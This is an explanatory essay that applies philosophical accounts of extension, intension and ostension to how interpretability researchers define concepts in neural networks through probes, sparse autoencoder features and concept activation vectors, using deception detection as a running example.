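# Extensional and Intensional Definitions of Concepts in Neural Network Interpretability

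## Two ways to define a concept inside a neural network

In logic, an extensional definition lists everything a term applies to, and an intensional definition states the condition a thing must meet for the term to apply. The things a term applies to are its *extension*, and the condition is its *intension*. For example, the list 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is the beginning of an extensional definition of the square numbers, though the list never ends. The rule "an integer times itself" is an intensional definition that covers all of them in one line.

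The distinction matters in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Researchers often report that a network "represents" or "has" a concept such as dog, truth or deception, but they seldom say what they mean by a concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of examples. They argue that the field already assumes this, because researchers interpret a part of a network by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise across contexts. Two descriptions that cover the same examples describe one concept under the first definition, but may describe two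 under the second.

### Same extension, different intension

Philosophers studied this problem long before neural networks existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces it through several sets of terms, including Rudolf Carnap's "extension" and "intension", and takes its standard example from Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet a person can learn something from hearing that the morning star is the evening star, but not from hearing that the morning star is the morning star.

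Terms are *coextensive* when they cover exactly the same cases. Carnap's example was "human" and "featherless biped", which apply to the same beings in the actual world but would not in a world with some other featherless creature on two legs. Carnap therefore treated the intension of a predicate as an assignment of an extension to every possible state of affairs. On this coarse reading, two terms share an intension only if they cover the same cases in every possible state of affairs.

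The coarse reading still merges things we may want to keep separate. The first n positive odd numbers always add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 = 9, for example), including when n is 0 and the sum is 0. So "an integer times itself" and "a sum of the first n positive odd numbers" pick out the same numbers in every possible world, although a person following one rule would take different steps from a person following the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) makes the same point with x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1. Someone who thinks of a function as a set of argument-value pairs will count these as one function, while someone who thinks of it as a rule of computation may well count two.

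Logicians who work on the foundations of mathematics call functions "intensional" when they are understood as rules. In the possible-worlds tradition, however, two concepts have the same intension if they yield the same verdicts in every possible world. Finer distinctions, between contents that are necessarily equivalent, are called "hyperintensional" (*Hyperintensionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). For example, the logician Moschovakis identifies the sense of an expression with an algorithm that computes what the expression denotes. A claim about an intension may thus concern only verdicts, or it may concern the particular description or procedure that produces them.

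A definition can succeed at one of these levels and fail at another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, and treats whether it gives the term the right sense as a separate question. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is extensionally adequate but not intensionally adequate, because someone else could have been the first President. "Water is H2O" is intensionally adequate, on the usual philosophical view, but does not give what speakers mean by "water".

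### Pointing at examples

An interpretability researcher who studies the concept of a dog starts from a *labelled sample*, a finite set of positive and negative examples that stands in for the extension of "dog", because nobody could write down the full extension. People often call such a sample an extensional definition. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Extensions and Intensions*, offers a stop sign, a red shirt and some blood as an extensional definition of red. A commenter on the essay later corrected the term, noting that an extensional definition would supply the complete set and that pointing at some of its members is an *ostensive definition*.

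The correction matters because an ostensive definition leaves the learner to generalise. Yudkowsky gives the example of a speaker who points to one tiger and whose listener takes the word to mean "dangerous animal" or "yellow thing". Similarly, suppose a teacher marks 0, 1, 4 and 9 as positive and the other whole numbers up to 11 as negative. One pupil may conclude that the positives are the squares, and another that they are the numbers that leave a remainder of 0, 1, 4 or 9 when divided by 12. Both pupils classify all twelve examples correctly, and they first disagree at 12, which is not a square but leaves a remainder of 0. Their rules are coextensive on the sample but not over all whole numbers, so a claim that two rules are coextensive means little unless it specifies the domain.

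Ostension often works anyway because the surroundings limit what the speaker could be referring to. In the encyclopedia's example, a person looks at a branch and names "the insect on that branch" Charlie. The name attaches to one insect even if the branch holds many, provided the others are too small to see. The description picks out a single insect among the things the person can see, though it would not do so in the world as a whole. A dataset is also a limited portion of the world, and the researcher sets those limits by choosing the dataset.

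### What researchers measure inside a network

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a series of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A list of d numbers can be treated as a point h in a space of d dimensions. In the simplest case, a *neuron* is one position in the list. A *direction* is a vector φ in the same space, and the product φ·h (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists) measures how strongly the activations point that way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, such directions correspond to concepts. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

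Single neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to one another, a phenomenon called polysemanticity. One response is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small additional network that rebuilds the activations h from a much larger set of units. A penalty during training keeps most units at zero for any given token. In the basic version, each unit computes w·h + b, where the weights w and the constant b are learned, and the unit is active when the result is positive. So each unit has both a rule and a set of inputs that satisfy it.

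That set need not match any English word. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's argument that a neuron in an image classifier that fires for both cats and cars detects a shape they share. Under their set-based definition, the inputs that activate the neuron form one concept. The neuron looks polysemantic only if we describe it with a vocabulary that has "cat" and "car" but no word for the shape.

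Researchers can connect activations with human concepts by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label ("this sentence is about a dog") from the activations. They can also start with a neuron or an autoencoder unit and write a *text label* for it, a short description of what it responds to. In an *intervention*, they change an activation, for instance by adding a multiple of some direction, and observe what the model does.

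A common score for a detector is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two sentences about dogs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two other sentences score 0.6 and 0.1. The dog sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank negatives above positives. Another common score, F1, falls when a detector misses positives or labels negatives as positive. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

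### Sample, verdicts and procedure

Arbital's *Intension vs. extension* applies the distinction to a network that sorts photographs into cats and non-cats. The extension of the network's concept is the set of photographs it classifies as cats, which almost certainly omits some cats and includes some non-cats. The intension is the network itself, with its weights and the rules by which numbers pass through it. This fine-grained reading is natural for an engineer, but unlike Carnap's, it doesn't capture what two networks have in common when their weights differ but they would classify every photograph anyone could ever take in the same way.

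It is therefore better to distinguish the labelled sample, the network's output for every possible input, and the *procedure*, the steps by which the network produces its outputs. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, a network is a function f from a space of inputs X to a space of outputs. A researcher who studies only behaviour sees the pairs (x, f(x)) for inputs x in a finite test set D, a small part of X. A researcher who studies mechanism examines the parameters and activations that compute f. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also distinguishes outputs from procedure, stating that the function alone is enough to describe what a language model does, but that interpretability requires understanding the underlying computation.

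A rule can score well on a sample of cases but match poorly over all of them. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 sparse autoencoders built for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and asked whether any unit corresponded to "begins with the letter b" or to the same concept for other letters. For each letter, they took the most selective unit that fired on 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with it. The unit for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule meant to describe the tokens in the b unit scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. Over all pairs of autoencoder and letter, only 5 per cent of the units came close to matching their letter, and the units tracked roughly "the letter near the start". The researchers could detect the discrepancy because a vocabulary is a finite list that they can check in full, but no such list exists for "dog", let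 alone "deception".

The same paper distinguishes two ways that units can match a concept. Units *separate* a concept if, within the data, they are jointly active on all of the concept's points and no others. They *approximate* it if the match also holds, up to a small error, across the whole activation space, including regions with no data points. A small error on the data does not guarantee a small error across the whole space, or vice versa.

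Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, contrasts extensional views with formal concept analysis, which starts from a table of objects and their attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with all the attributes they share, provided that no other object in the table has all of those attributes. Xiong calls this an intensional abstraction, but it is intensional only in a limited sense, because within the table each half of the pair determines the other. If two attributes apply to the same objects in the table, as "human" and "featherless biped" might, every formal concept that includes one also includes the other, so the pair doesn't show which attribute determines membership.

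Research on procedures also relies on samples. A *circuit* is a part of a network's computation whose components jointly produce some behaviour. In one line of work that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers specify the behaviour with a dataset of queries and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the network's performance on that dataset. They draw a conclusion about the procedure from a score on a labelled sample.

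### Two meanings of "feature"

It can also be unclear what has the extension. Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, what that state represents. The lines on a map are vehicles, and the territory is the content. Iwan Williams (2024) shows in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* that interpretability researchers have used the word "feature" for both. In an influential 2020 paper, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", using the word for parts of the network. Elsewhere in the same paper, they described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of the picture.

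Researchers have defined "feature" both as content, meaning what a network represents, and as a vehicle, meaning the part of the network that represents it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions: any function of the input, an interpretable property of the input, or a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. All three describe content, though the third identifies that content by reference to a vehicle, the neuron. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, treat features as vehicles by defining them as the fundamental units of a network's representations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that the term is used for neurons, directions and components of circuits. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity,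 learning order, position, and more* (2024) separates the two senses more cleanly. It reserves "feature" for the result of applying some function to the input and uses "feature representation" for the part of the network's activity that one can predict from the feature.

Either convention works if people use it consistently. Researchers now tend to use "feature" for the vehicle, the part of the network that carries the content, so it is simplest to let the word mean a neuron, a direction or an autoencoder unit, and to call the curve or the dog's head a *property* of the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this separation helps in practice, because researchers can then ask which contents a network represents separately from which parts of the network carry them.

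The extension of the property "being about a dog" is the set of sentences about dogs, and the extension of a feature is the set of sentences that activate it. Researchers who report a "dog feature" have usually compared these two sets on a sample, but a close match does not show whether the feature represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things. Under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, a feature's activation must both predict the concept's presence and causally affect it. A researcher would test the causal effect by intervening on the activation.

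Suppose a team finds a direction that separates deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.99, and that adding the direction to the activations makes the model deceive more often. The team concludes that the network has the concept of deception. Has the team shown that the direction fits a labelled sample, that it would classify every possible case correctly, or that the network tells deception from honesty by a particular procedure?

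## Why neither examples nor descriptions settle a concept

A team with a direction that seems to track deception can try to specify the concept by labelling more answers, or by writing a description of deception and checking the direction against it. Philosophers questioned both methods long before probes existed. Their examples concern animals, emeralds, sums and glasses of water, but most of their arguments apply to labelled datasets with little change.

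### Hearts and kidneys

Quine (1951) notes in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps true of the same creatures but differ in meaning, much like Carnap's "human" and "featherless biped". The meaning of a term therefore can't be its extension.

A researcher might label ten thousand animals by whether they have a heart. If Quine's two terms do cover the same creatures, a classifier that responds only to kidneys will get a perfect score. Testing it on another ten thousand animals would not reveal the mistake, because the terms agree on the whole population as well as on the sample. More data can help rule out a rival rule only if that rule labels some animals in the sampled population differently.

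A patient who lives on dialysis after surgeons have removed both kidneys has a heart but no kidneys, so one such patient in the sample would be enough to tell the two rules apart. Random sampling would seldom include one, but a researcher who already suspected that the classifier was tracking kidneys would know to look for one.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's best-known example involves rules that give the same answers for everything people have examined so far but different answers for some other real things. *Nominalism and Its Aftermath* (Shottenkirk, 2009) quotes his definition of the invented predicate "grue", which applies to a thing examined before a certain time t just in case it is green, and to any other thing just in case it is blue. An emerald can be grue without changing colour, since one first dug up after t is grue if it was blue all along.

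Suppose that t is still in the future and that every emerald examined so far is green. Then every one of them is also grue. If every generalisation gained support from each of its instances, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" would now have the same support, even though they make opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after t. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* concludes that not all generalisations gain support from their instances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), anyone who learns by induction has to tell "projectible" predicates, which one may extend to new cases, from the rest.

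Goodman argued that "grue" looks gerrymandered, with a date in its definition, only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as "grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t". Goodman thought "green" is favoured for its long record in people's past predictions, which he called entrenchment. Whether or not he was right, the preference for "green" comes from the people who study the emeralds and not from the emeralds in the sample.

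For any concept C and any labelled sample D, one can build a grue-like rival that fits every label in D and disagrees with C on everything else. There are also enormously many less extreme rivals. Suppose the concept applies to the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the labels of the first twelve are fixed, as the teacher did with 0, 1, 4 and 9. Each of the remaining 88 numbers can be in or out, so 2⁸⁸ sets fit the labels, or about 3 × 10²⁶. The squares are one of them. Nobody considers most of the others, since most have no description much shorter than a list of their members.

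More than one rule can fit the same training data, and which one a network tends to learn depends on its architecture and on how its developers trained it. That rule is often the one people find natural, or such networks would be useless on new data. But the labels alone don't guarantee this in a particular case.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) applies a similar construction to what a speaker means by a word. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, explains the problem with the example of someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the person always meant *quus* by "+", so the answer should be 5. Quus gives the sum when both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Every previous sum the person has done fits both addition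 and quus.

Goodman asks which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person made "+" mean plus. Past answers can't be that fact, since they fit quus equally well. The person might appeal to a rule, such as "count out two heaps, push them together and count the result". But the person has also used the word "count" only finitely often, and the sceptic can reinterpret it so that it gives 5 for large heaps. Adding a description to the examples therefore leaves the same problem, because someone has to understand the words in the description.

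A more promising answer is that the person *would have* said 125 if anyone had asked. On this view, what someone means by "+" is determined by their dispositions, the answers they would give even in cases that may never arise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* groups the objections under finitude, systematic error and normativity. People have no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. Many people are disposed to forget to carry a digit, yet we don't conclude that they mean some function other than addition. Meaning is also supposed to determine what a person ought to answer, and a disposition determines only what they will answer.

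The puzzle also arises outside arithmetic. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on meaning* applies it to the word "table". In a similar case in Kripke's book, "table" has perhaps always meant *tabair*, which covers any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower and any chair found there. If someone has never been to the Eiffel Tower, their past use of the word fits both meanings.

In interpretability, the puzzle applies first to the annotators who label the data. Suppose they mark five thousand answers as deceptive or honest, and none of the answers is a poker bluff. The team can't tell from these labels whether the annotators meant "deceptive" to include bluffs, and the annotators may never have considered the question.

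The argument also applies to the network. A network with a fixed limit on input length accepts only finitely many inputs, and its weights determine an output for each, so the finitude objection is much weaker here. The objection from error is still as strong, because a complete table of the network's outputs would not show which ones are mistakes. If a network classifies some wolves as dogs, it may have the concept of a dog and misapply it, or it may have a broader concept that includes those wolves. Philosophers call this Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem.

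### Games, birds and odd numbers

A definition can also fail to settle a concept, because the things the concept covers may have no defining feature in common. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what is common to everything we call a game. Not all games are competitive, since patience has only one player. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and some games take none. Wittgenstein finds overlapping similarities, like those in a family where one member shares the build of a second and the eyes of a third, but no single feature that belongs to every game and only to games.

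The argument relies on counterexamples, so it can't rule out that someone will one day find the right definition. Some philosophers think Bernard Suits did so in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as making a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Even if they are right, people used the word "game" competently for centuries without that definition, so a speaker can have a concept without being able to define it.

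The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, in *Family Resemblances* (1975), asked people to list the attributes of twenty items in each of six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles. Hardly any attributes applied to every item in a category. People rated the items that shared the most attributes with the others as the best examples. According to the prototype theory that grew out of such work, people judge whether something is a bird by how closely it resembles typical birds, so robins are clearer cases than penguins. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978) asked people twice, about a month apart, whether various items belonged to a category, and many changed their answers about items of intermediate typicality.

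These findings count against the idea that people carry strict definitions in their heads, but typicality ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman (1983), in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*, found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples of an odd number than others, even though the same people agree that a number is either odd or not. Oddness has a strict definition, so a concept can have both a sharp boundary and typical members. The shifting judgments that McCloskey and Glucksberg recorded are harder to reconcile with strict definitions.

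A similar ambiguity affects any detector that returns a score. Suppose a direction φ is meant to represent "bird", and φ·h is higher for sentences about robins than for sentences about penguins. The direction may track how typical a bird is, or it may track whether something is a bird but give less certain scores for atypical birds. Both kinds of direction would have an AUROC near 1 on a sample full of robins, sparrows, chairs and hammers.

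People can also make a strict definition where none existed. Quine, following Carnap, calls this *explication*. It keeps a word's established use in clear cases and sharpens it elsewhere. Quine adds that two explications may work equally well in the clear cases but differ in the others. Suppose one team defines deception as "stating what the model represents as false" and another defines it as "causing a false belief on purpose." They may agree on every clear case in their data, but they will disagree about a statement that is true but misleading, and ordinary usage may not settle which team is right.

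### Water on Twin Earth

Some concepts are hard to describe, and some descriptions leave borderline cases open. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that even a detailed description that a speaker accepts and uses without trouble can fail to determine what a word applies to.

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a substance with a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. Under normal conditions nobody can tell XYZ from water, and Twin Earth's English speakers call it "water". In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and an exact counterpart on Twin Earth would have had the same thoughts about "water" and described it in the same words, as a clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain. Putnam maintains that the word nonetheless covered H₂O on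 Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. If he is right, what the two speakers have in their heads does not determine what their words cover.

The argument depends on the judgement that a glass of XYZ brought to Earth in 1750 would not have been water, even though everybody would have called it water. Those who share the judgement usually explain it by saying that speakers use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around them, and that being the same liquid depends on hidden structure. Some philosophers reject the judgement, and others accept it but argue that the two speakers still share a narrower kind of meaning. The argument is more convincing for liquids, metals and species than for words such as "bachelor", where there is no hidden structure to discover.

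In Putnam's second example, he could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same vague idea of both, a large deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm", the word referred to elms and not beeches, because other speakers can tell the difference and he deferred to them. Language models learn their words from human text, so a model's description of "elm" might likewise be too vague to pick out elms, even though the word refers only to elms in the language the model learned from.

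The description could not settle what counts as water, so speakers rely on examples. They point to the liquid in the lake, and chemists later work out what makes something the same liquid. Pointing works only because some kind of sameness is relevant, and a sample of lake water does not show whether that is sameness of chemical composition, appearance or use.

### Three angles and three sides

Even a description that classifies every possible case may fit more than one concept, as with the two rules for the square numbers.

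A closed figure with straight sides has as many angles as sides, since each side ends at a corner where the next begins. Any such figure that is triangular (has three angles) must therefore be trilateral (have three sides), and vice versa. But the words express different conditions. A person can check the first by counting corners and the second by counting sides, and someone new to geometry could understand both words and still wonder whether they always apply to the same figures. The match also depends on the figure being closed, since three strokes joined in a zigzag make three sides but only two angles.

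The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intensional logic gives a related example. A triangle is equilateral if and only if it is equiangular, yet someone may call it trivial that an equilateral triangle is equilateral and deny that it is trivial that an equilateral triangle is equiangular. A rhombus has equal sides but can have unequal angles, and a rectangle has equal angles but can have unequal sides. Two people whose rules match on every possible triangle can therefore discover that their rules differ by looking at four-sided figures.

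Frege introduced the notion of sense to explain how such pairs differ. He had once held that "a = b" is a statement about signs, meaning that both designate the same object. But people can choose any sign for any object, so this view does not explain why we learn something about the sky from "the morning star is the evening star". He therefore gave each expression a sense as well as a reference, and tied the sense to how the expression presents its object. The sense is public, unlike the private images a speaker may associate with a word. An expression can also have a sense without referring to anything, as with "the least rapidly convergent series", since no such series exists.

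The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics* describes how Carnap made the idea more exact using possible states of affairs. A *state-description* contains, for each of the simplest sentences of a language, either the sentence or its negation, so it describes one way the world could be. The rules of the language alone determine a predicate's intension, but finding its extension usually also requires investigating the facts.

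This exact standard merges pairs such as "triangular" and "trilateral" once the rules of the language include the geometry that links them. Carnap saw the problem and proposed, for some purposes, a stricter relation that also requires two expressions to have the same structure, built from parts with matching intensions. Alonzo Church considered several standards for when two expressions share a sense. The strictest separates senses as far as possible, and a looser one merges them whenever logic guarantees that the expressions are equal. No standard has won general acceptance. How finely to divide concepts seems to depend on the purpose. A researcher who only wants to predict a network's outputs can use a coarser division than one who wants to know how the network produces them.

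### Asking Karl about unicorns

Quine doubted the distinction between a term's intension and its extension. In *Two Dogmas*, he considers the proposal that two terms are synonymous if replacing one with the other never makes a true sentence false. In a language that can only state which things satisfy which predicates, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would pass this test if their extensions match. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language makes the test strict enough to distinguish them, because "Necessarily, all creatures with a heart have a heart" is true and "Necessarily, all creatures with a heart have a kidney" is false. But "necessarily" here means "true by virtue of meaning", so a person must already understand synonymy, which the test was meant to explain, in order to understand the stricter test.

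In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) describes a procedure that a field linguist could follow. The linguist shows things to Karl, a German speaker, and notes whether he applies a word to them, denies that it applies or declines to judge. Two linguists could agree on which actual things Karl calls *Pferd* and still write different dictionary entries, one translating it as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, showing Karl actual animals cannot settle which entry to use. According to what Carnap calls the extensionalist thesis, which he attributes to Quine, neither entry is wrong and the linguists may choose whichever is more convenient.

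Carnap's alternative is for the linguist to describe something like a horse but with one horn in the middle of its forehead, or show a picture of one, and ask Karl whether he would call it a *Pferd*. A yes supports the second entry and a no supports the first, so the entries are rival empirical hypotheses. Carnap also gives the example of *Einhorn* (unicorn) and *Kobold* (goblin), two words with the same empty extension. A dictionary that swapped their translations would make no mistake about any actual thing, yet Carnap doubts that anyone who had learned both languages in daily life would accept it.

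The intension of a word for a speaker is roughly the general condition a thing must meet before the speaker is willing to apply the word to it. This condition may be vague even where the extension is not. Karl can sort the animals now alive into humans and others almost without hesitation, but he may not be able to say whether a creature halfway between man and lion is human, because he has never had to decide. Carnap concludes that the intension of the word *Mensch* (human being) is not quite clear even to Karl. A team that asks its annotators about invented cases of deception, such as a thermostat built to display the wrong temperature, should expect that they will sometimes have no answer either.

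### Carnap's robot

An intension in this sense is a disposition, and Carnap points out that one can investigate a disposition in two ways. To find out whether a car can accelerate at a given rate, one can drive it or study the engine and calculate. Only the first method is practical with Karl, because physiology can't yet predict what he will say. Carnap therefore replaces Karl with a robot whose blueprint the investigator has (*Philosophical Studies*, p. 43).

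The robot has one input for looking at objects, another for reading a description of a kind of object, and a third for a predicate. It answers yes or no, or abstains. An investigator can question it as the linguist questioned Karl, or can derive a general result from its blueprint and the laws of physics. For instance, the result might be that the robot answers yes to the predicate "Q" exactly when it sees something with property F₁, and no exactly when it sees something with property F₂. The boundary of the intension then lies somewhere between F₁ and F₂. On page 44 Carnap calls this structural method "more powerful than the behavioristic method", because it can give a general answer, and in favourable circumstances a complete one.

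The investigator can calculate what the robot would say if someone showed it a unicorn. Carnap finds a harder case in iron that is liquid at 60 °F. The calculation assumes that iron is solid at that temperature, since otherwise the robot's cogwheels might melt. Adding the premise that the robot is looking at liquid iron would contradict this assumption. The investigator can still calculate how the robot would respond to a description of liquid iron on a punched card, and so can use text to test a concept on cases that the laws of nature rule out.

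Researchers who have a network's weights are in principle in the position of Carnap's investigator, because they have the full blueprint and can calculate the response to any input by running the network. But each run gives the response to only one input, which the behaviouristic method would also have given. The advantage of Carnap's structural method is that it can give a general result, and this requires knowing which properties of the input determine the response. The rule for a simple autoencoder unit, that it is active when w·h + b is positive, is general and exact. But the rule is about activations, and no one can tell from it alone which sentences will produce activations that satisfy it.

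Allen's *Carnap's Robot Redux* proposes carrying out the thought experiment with a language model in place of the robot. The investigator prompts the model with an ordinary-language definition of a concept and a description of an individual, and the model classifies the individual as falling under the concept or not. The model thus serves as an intension in the possible-worlds sense. Allen suggests checking a newly proposed definition by comparing the model's classifications with the facts recorded in a knowledge base such as Wikidata.

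The proposal is brief and reports no experiments, and Allen accepts that it depends on whether one can trust a language model to capture the meaning of a concept. It also departs from Carnap. Allen writes that the investigator gives Carnap's robot a definition, but in the 1955 paper the robot receives only the predicate, together with an object or a description. Including a definition in the prompt tests how well the model applies *that definition*. To find out what the model itself treats as deception, the investigator would have to leave the definition out and vary the cases, as the linguist did with Karl. Either way, the method relies on the model's answers and doesn't use the blueprint.

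### What the answers can and cannot decide

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, concedes that asking about imaginary cases distinguishes "goblin" from "unicorn". His first reservation is that the linguist must decide which descriptions to allow, since it would be useless to ask Karl whether he would apply the word *Einhorn* to an *Einhorn*. Quine prefers to use the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, which he defines as the class of sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, paired with the class that would prompt dissent. A linguist can estimate these classes from the first day, before sharing enough language with the speaker to describe anything.

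The more serious objection applies to Carnap's test and to Quine's own notion. A linguist hears people say "Gavagai" when rabbits go by. Suppose the region has a kind of fly that stays near rabbits, and everyone there knows it. A local who sees the fly above a vague movement in the grass assents to "Gavagai?", but the linguist, who doesn't know about the fly, would not assent to "Rabbit?". Quine sees no experiment that would justify the natural explanation, that the words have the same meaning and the local merely has extra information, over the alternative that the meaning of "Gavagai" changed to include the fly when people learned about it. The linguist can filter out what one speaker knows by asking several others, but not what the whole community knows.

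Neural networks raise the same problem. Suppose a model flags an insurance claim as deceptive because the claimant bought the policy two days before the fire. The purchase date might be part of the model's concept of deception, or it might be evidence the model uses to infer deception. The model would classify ordinary claims the same way in either case. A claim that mentions the two days but also states that the claimant was honest would help distinguish these possibilities, and in practice we learn a good deal from such cases. Quine's point is that they reveal further dispositions to respond, and a list of dispositions doesn't show which reflect the meaning of a concept and which reflect knowledge about the world.

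Working with extensions is still defensible despite these problems. Quine thought meanings were too elusive to support a fruitful science, partly because nobody could say when two meanings were the same. He held that for most purposes agreement in extension is as close to synonymy as we need. Stein describes the ideal behind this view as a language in which scientists can agree on which objects they are talking about. Two laboratories that dispute the meaning of "deceptive" can still check whether a detector flagged answer 3,417. Carnap accepted that extensions are scientifically sound. The linguist has to generalise from the things Karl has judged to those he hasn't, but Carnap thought all empirical concepts involve that risk.

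Carnap's questions about unicorns fit the extensionalist outlook better than the dispute suggests. Each answer adds a verdict, extending the list of cases from actual things to possible ones. An extensionalist can accept the longer list without calling it a meaning. But the questions can't distinguish two words that get the same verdict in every case. Karl will give the same answer about "triangular" and "trilateral" for every closed figure that the linguist draws or describes. With a robot, an investigator might learn from the blueprint that it counts corners for one word and edges for the other, which no list of its answers would show.

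In *Word and Object*, Quine argues that observing speakers does not settle even a word's extension. Someone who points to a rabbit also points to its attached parts and to a brief stage of its life, so "Gavagai" could be true of any of these and people would still assent to it on the same occasions. Investigators can check only the pattern of assent and dissent. For a deception detector, the corresponding record is a list of inputs and their scores. A team can publish this list and others can rerun it, but the claim that the network "has the concept of deception" cannot be tested until someone names the further cases, or the facts about the procedure, that would count against it.

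## Probes: defining a concept by labelled examples

A probe turns a list of labelled examples into a rule for classifying new ones. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used probes to find concepts that nobody had trained the network to recognise. A user of their method defines a concept "simply by choosing a set of examples", without writing down what the examples have in common. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

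### From examples to a direction

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for "horse" in an image classifier. The researcher gathers pictures with a horse (the positives) and pictures without one (the negatives), runs them all through the network and records the activations at one layer. Each picture becomes a point h in a space of d dimensions, where d is the number of activations in the layer. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which gives every point a probability of being a positive:

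p(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. Fitting the probe means searching for the d weights in w and the constant b that make this loss as small as possible:

L(w, b) = −(mean of log p(h) over the positives) − (mean of log(1 − p(h)) over the negatives)

A positive example that gets a probability of 0.9 contributes −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to its mean. One that gets 0.1 contributes about 2.3, so confident mistakes raise the mean the most.

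The fitted probe classifies a picture as a horse when p(h) is above 0.5, which happens exactly when w·h + b is positive. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a flat boundary, or hyperplane, perpendicular to w. Dividing w by its length gives a direction φ = w/‖w‖, which Kim and colleagues named a *concept activation vector*. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out pictures, which were not used to fit it.

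Some researchers subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples instead of fitting a classifier. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that this gives almost the same direction as ridge regression, another way to fit a linear classifier, if the two classes are the same size and the regression's penalty on large weights is strong.

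The direction reflects whatever distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones, whether or not the researcher intended it. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the training pictures.

### Any labels will fit

Even a randomly chosen set of pictures produces a concept activation vector, as Kim and colleagues warn. Suppose we assign each of 100 pictures a target y of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and look for a w and b with w·h + b = y for every picture. This gives 100 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If d is several thousand, the equations have a solution for any sequence of coin tosses, unless the 100 activation vectors happen to be affinely dependent.

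In two dimensions, a straight line can separate three points under all eight possible labellings, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. With four points at the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Each added dimension increases by one the number of points that can be separated under every labelling, so 99 dimensions are enough for 100 points.

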